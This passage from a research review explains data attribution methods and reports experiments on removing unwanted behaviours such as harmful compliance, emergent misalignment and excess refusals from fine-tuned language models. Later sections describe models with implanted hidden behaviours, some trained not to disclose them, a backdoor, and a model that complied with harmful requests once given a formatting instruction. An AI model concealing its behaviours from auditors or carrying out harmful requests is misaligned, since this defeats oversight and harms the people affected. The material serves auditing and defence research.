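φᵢ = V(D) − V(D without i)

where V(D) is the score of a model trained on the dataset D. They use V for accuracy, but it can also stand for how often the model shows an unwanted behaviour.

Retraining the model without each example in turn would take 25,000 extra training runs for a dataset of 25,000 examples. The results would also be noisy, because changing only the random seed can alter a model's behaviour more than removing one example would.

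Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining. The calculation starts from the finished model and works out how its weights would shift if one example counted slightly more. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the formula as

I_f(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

where z is the example, θ is the trained weights and f is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log probability of a set of sycophantic answers. Reading from right to left, the formula has three parts:

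- ∇ℓ(z; θ) is the example's gradient. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- H, the Hessian, records how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the movement in directions where the rest of the data holds the weights firmly in place.
- ∇f(θ) converts the remaining movement into a change in the behaviour.

A positive score means giving the example more weight would strengthen the behaviour. Removing one of n examples lowers its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change is −I_f(z)/n. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC, which handles each layer separately. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, that training has reached it, and that the change in the data is tiny. Large language models don't meet the first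 two conditions, and removing thousands of examples violates the third.

### Why single scores mislead about groups

If two examples are duplicates, removing either changes almost nothing, because the other still teaches the same thing. Removing both may change a lot. An invented model with one weight shows how wide the gap can be. The weight θ is the strength of an unwanted trait. Each of k identical examples pulls it towards 1, and the rest of the data pulls it weakly towards 0, so training minimises

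k · ½(1 − θ)² + 0.1 · ½θ²

The minimum is at θ = k/(k + 0.1).

| Copies | Strength of the trait | Fall after removing one copy | Predicted fall after removing all (influence functions) | Actual fall after removing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 0.952 | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.952 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

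With 100 copies, the trait is strongest and each copy's score is lowest. By then the model fits the copies almost perfectly, so their gradients are close to zero. Differently worded examples that teach the same lesson would behave in much the same way.

The prediction for the whole group is so poor because influence functions add up the scores of its members. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained simple classifiers on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. The predictions were often far from the true effects and usually too small. But they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, so an auditor could have used them to find the groups with the largest effects.

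Koh and colleagues could not fully explain this success and showed that it isn't guaranteed. When a group consists of copies of one example, the size of the underestimate depends on how much other data supports the same lesson, so two groups with the same predicted effect can have very different actual effects. They also constructed groups whose predicted change had the wrong sign. They studied classifiers with a single best solution and left open whether the pattern holds for neural networks.

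### Scores that take combinations into account

Ghorbani and Zou's alternative to leave-one-out is Data Shapley, which averages an example's contribution over every possible subset S of the other examples:

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. If A and B are duplicates, A adds the full value when B is absent and nothing when B is present, so its score is ½ instead of 0. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that redundant examples share the value equally. It objects that, if developers paid for data this way, someone could collect half the value of a dataset by copying it.

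A different weakness matters more for tracing harm. Suppose A and B are instead two clues that reveal a secret only together, like the parity examples earlier. In both cases, the behaviour has strength 1 when both examples are in the training set.

| | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley score of each | What removes the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates (either is enough) | 0 | ½ | Removing both |
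| Clues (both are needed) | 1 | ½ | Removing either |

The Shapley scores are the same although the remedies differ. A similar calculation would assign part of the credit for the German backdoor to the clean number lists in Clarke and colleagues' mixture, even though the lists are harmless by themselves.

The number of training runs needed for the exact calculation grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the result by sampling. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, also train on many subsets, but use the results to fit a linear formula, with one coefficient per training example, that predicts a model's output from the list of examples it was trained on. They trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training pictures, and the formula's predictions for new random subsets correlated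 with the real outputs at more than 0.99. From the coefficients, they estimated that for about half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 training pictures chosen for that test picture would make the classifier get it wrong.

This is good evidence that attribution can work when researchers are able to retrain the model enough times. But each classifier took only 17 seconds to train, and nobody could train a large language model hundreds of thousands of times. A linear formula also has no term for pairs of examples. If fitted to random halves of the data, it would give A and B coefficients of ½ each in both rows of the table.

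### Repeated facts in a language model

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested whether repetition hides the source of a fact in a real language model. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about invented functions, each of which always returns the same value. Because the functions were invented, they knew exactly which documents taught each one. They then asked the model about a function and checked how many of its N documents were among the N with the highest attribution scores.

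When each function had one document, the attribution method TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per function, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's rate fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents with the same format as the test questions, TRAK found almost nothing. A plain word search did well throughout, because the documents contained the functions' unusual names.

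Part of the cause is the same as in the invented example. If the model gives a token the probability p, the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of 1 − p, which approaches zero as the model learns the token. The scores also average over a whole document, although only a few of its tokens express the fact. Yu and colleagues changed the loss to remove the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per function, these changes raised the share found by a simple gradient method from 1% to 100%.

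The improvement partly carried over to an existing benchmark of real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining the model lowered its accuracy on those facts by 8% with the old loss and by 40% with the new one. So some attribution failures come from poor scoring, and researchers can fix them. But every relevant document in the main test stated or directly illustrated its fact, so the test doesn't show whether the same method could find the evidence for a latent fact, where the useful signal isn't in a few informative tokens.

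### When removing the examples didn't help

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) tried to remove ordinary habits from a chat model. They started from OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, after it had been through pretraining and "mid-training". Mid-training is an extra stage on 100 billion tokens that focuses on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. To keep costs down, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the official fine-tuning data.

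They chose seven behaviours that were more common after this fine-tuning:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- mentioning ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal politics
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they scored every training example with EK-FAC, with an LLM judge that read the examples, and with methods based on the model's activations, including a probe (a simple classifier trained to recognise the behaviour from the activations). They then removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples, fine-tuned again from the same starting point, and asked the new model 100 questions. For comparison, they also removed 10% at random.

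Except for refusals, removing the highest-scoring examples generally worked no better than removing examples at random, even when 25% were removed. A probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had hardly learned to act as an assistant and scored low on everything else too. Most surprisingly, removing 10% of the data did not make the model use phrases like "your feelings are valid" less often, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained one. Deleting the markup for bold from the training data also did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

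Rosser and Lee then fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone. Refusals did not increase, but the other six behaviours still appeared, although bold text and validation of feelings were weaker. When they added the top quarter of the refusal examples to the coding data, refusals came back, which is good evidence that those examples cause refusals.

A control experiment suggests that the methods can work. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each method to remove half of the mixture.

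| How the researchers chose what to remove | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.72% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0.00% |

Filtering with the LLM judge worked as well as filtering with the true labels. EK-FAC, the only one of these methods that estimates influence, barely beat random removal. It removed slightly more bad examples than the activation method but left about twice as much misalignment, so some bad examples must matter more than others.

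### Two explanations and some objections

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. All the fine-tuning data may contribute slightly to the behaviours, as in subliminal learning, so there is no small group of examples to remove. Alternatively, the model may already have learned an assistant persona that includes these habits, and fine-tuning on almost any chat data brings it out.

They favour the second explanation for OLMo 3, whose mid-training data included instructions and reasoning similar to the fine-tuning data. Starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay" made it behave more like the fine-tuned model without any fine-tuning. For some behaviours, either adding "Okay" or counting only the mid-trained model's usable answers closed the whole gap between the two models, but adding "Okay" did not increase refusals. In another test, they cut off responses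 just before a behaviour appeared and let both models continue. The results suggested that fine-tuning had taught the model only to refuse requests and to validate feelings.

The second explanation therefore doesn't fit validating feelings well, because fine-tuning seems to have taught the model this behaviour, yet removing data still failed. The first explanation fits better. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment on OLMo 3 before mid-training, removing 10% of the data worked somewhat better, especially for feelings, as we would expect if mid-training had supplied some of the persona.

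One commenter on the post objected that its title suggests a result about data filtering in general. The researchers agreed that the work has no bearing on filtering pretraining data, so it doesn't contradict experiments such as *Deep Ignorance*. The bold result is less secure than the others, because another commenter used Claude to attempt a quick replication and reported that removing bold from the right part of the data did reduce bold answers. That commenter also found bold text in 69% of the original model's answers, compared with 29% in the post, but warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways.

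One researcher on *Phantom Transfer* suggested that the two explanations work together, with faint features throughout the text strengthening a persona that has the unwanted habit. According to the reply, the paper's examples may instead each slightly favour the planted opinion in a way that a real expert could recognise. Nobody has tested which view is right.

The training run's small compute budget is a further limitation. The fine-tuned model gave usable assistant-like answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official OLMo 3, so some differences in the scores may reflect how well a model had learned to answer questions at all.

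### Deleting an example and rewriting it

Luo and colleagues found a similar failure in four other fine-tuning runs, on open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied whether a model declines to answer questions that have no known answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then deleted these or doubled their weight. The effects were weak and sometimes in the wrong direction.

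They then kept the selected questions but replaced the responses with ones that declined to answer. This made the models decline unanswerable questions much more often, and it worked better than rewriting the same number of random examples. The examples selected by influence score therefore do matter for the behaviour, even though deleting them did little. Deletion probably had little effect because the remaining examples still teach the same behaviour, whereas rewritten examples teach the model to decline.

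Rewriting has its own side effects. When Luo and colleagues used it to strengthen refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B, the model's score on one set of harmful prompts rose from 0.79 to 0.88, but its score on a test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests fell from 0.52 to 0.25 (higher is better). Deletion had no consistent effect on refusals in this experiment. It worked for Rosser and Lee, but they removed a share of the data four to ten times as large, and their best results came from probes and LLM judges.

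### Where attribution has worked

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Xiao and Aranguri, traced a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. Before preference training, OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards, it complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The compliance rate rose from 0% to 95% for one request, which asked the model to spread false information about a competitor.

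The method scores each training example by comparing two differences in the model's activations. For 150 prompts where the behaviour had changed, the researchers subtracted the activations for the old response from those for the new one and averaged the results. For each training example, they subtracted the activations for the worse response from those for the better one. Examples whose difference pointed in the same direction as the average got the highest scores.

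Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 examples and repeating the preference training cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on those examples instead cut it by 78%, but slightly worsened results in mathematics. The responses in the dataset came from 20 language models, and dropping all the examples involving four of them cut the behaviour by 84%. That last figure is somewhat inflated, because it is the best result from four different sets of models, each picked by a different ranking method.

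Scoring the whole dataset with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for an LLM judge. The other two methods did better when the researchers removed only a few examples, but the probe did best when they removed 30,000.

In each of the five highest-scoring examples, the prompt asked for something crude or offensive, and the labels preferred a response that complied over one that refused. A careful reader could have objected to each one, but the developers had no reason to look for this pattern among 378,000 examples.

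Another weakness of ordinary influence functions is that they often pick out examples that share words with the test question. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) address this in *Concept Influence* by replacing f in the formula with a measure of how strongly a concept, such as a persona vector for "evil", appears in the model's activations. They tested the method on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, including poor medical advice and insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the trait in every case, and the method outperformed ordinary influence functions each time.

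They also show that simpler scores, including the one used in the *Persona Vectors* audit, are rough approximations of theirs. The simplest was 20 times faster and often nearly as good, but it sometimes failed completely when the subject of the bad examples had little to do with the trait, as when mistakes in school mathematics made a model more "evil".

Kowal and colleagues then used OASST1, a real collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its score for evil from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the fastest method ranked safest gave the same score for following instructions and an evil score of 0.8. The result is useful, but the harm was small to begin with, and using less data would by itself have limited the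 change.

Attribution methods have also found small numbers of openly unsafe examples in large harmless datasets. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran two tests with unsafe conversations from different sources, hiding 97 in one test and 65 in the other among more than 41,000 ordinary conversations. They used a classifier and human reviewers to confirm a few of the unsafe examples, then searched for others with similar gradients. This found more of them than standard safety classifiers did, and retraining without them made the model safer. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, reports a similar advantage over a classifier in one setting after removing just 30 examples.

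Using a model's whole unsafe response as the target worked less well, because most words in the response are harmless and make the comparison less precise. The later version of the work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reduces the contribution of these words and reports significant improvements. Yu and colleagues found a similar problem in their documents about invented functions.

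### What separates success from failure

Attribution works best when a limited group of examples teaches something that the rest of the data doesn't. Coding problems don't teach a model to refuse, for example, so a model trained without the refusal examples doesn't learn to refuse. But a model can still learn to present both sides of a question after the examples that show this habit are removed, because many other examples, including coding problems, also bring it out. Removing fine-tuning data also can't erase a habit the model learned before fine-tuning.

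The biased coins show how hard it is to remove a behaviour when the evidence for it is spread across many examples, even with perfect attribution scores. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time produces about 1,200 heads and 300 tails in 1,500 flips. If an attribution method correctly identifies the heads as the evidence for the bias, and a developer removes 150 of them (10% of the data), the remaining flips are still about 78% heads. The developer would have to remove 900 heads, or 60% of the data, to make the coin look fair.

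Most of the successes also involve examples that look bad when someone reads them. In Rosser and Lee's control, the method that worked best was an LLM judge that read one example at a time, and a good screen could have removed the same examples before training. In such cases, attribution helps most clearly by showing developers what to look for, as it did in OLMo 2's preference data. None of these experiments removed a latent fact, or a trait carried by number lists, by finding the examples behind it.

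### Auditing the trained model

A developer can also test the trained model directly, without finding the examples. In principle, this works however the behaviour arose, but the developer has to know what to test, as the German backdoor showed.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests how well such audits work on 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours. Some of the models were also trained against disclosing these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model with a choice of tools. It did best with tools that use other language models to write varied prompts for the model being investigated. Tools that examine a model's internal workings sometimes helped, but several tools that performed well on their own did not make the agent more successful.

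Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made auditing harder still. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence that the behaviour is absent for some models than for others.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests another approach, fine-tuning a limited number of a model's parameters to reveal its hidden behaviours. The researchers first screened 13 of the *AuditBench* models and kept those that showed their documented behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen model did. Seven qualified, and the method worked on all seven. A hidden behaviour can be weak or rare even when the auditor knows the trigger,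 as with the other six, and the experiment doesn't show whether the method would find it in such cases.

Developers can act on a finding of unwanted behaviour without knowing which examples caused the behaviour, as Anthropic did when it dropped some of the business training it had used for Claude Opus 4.7.
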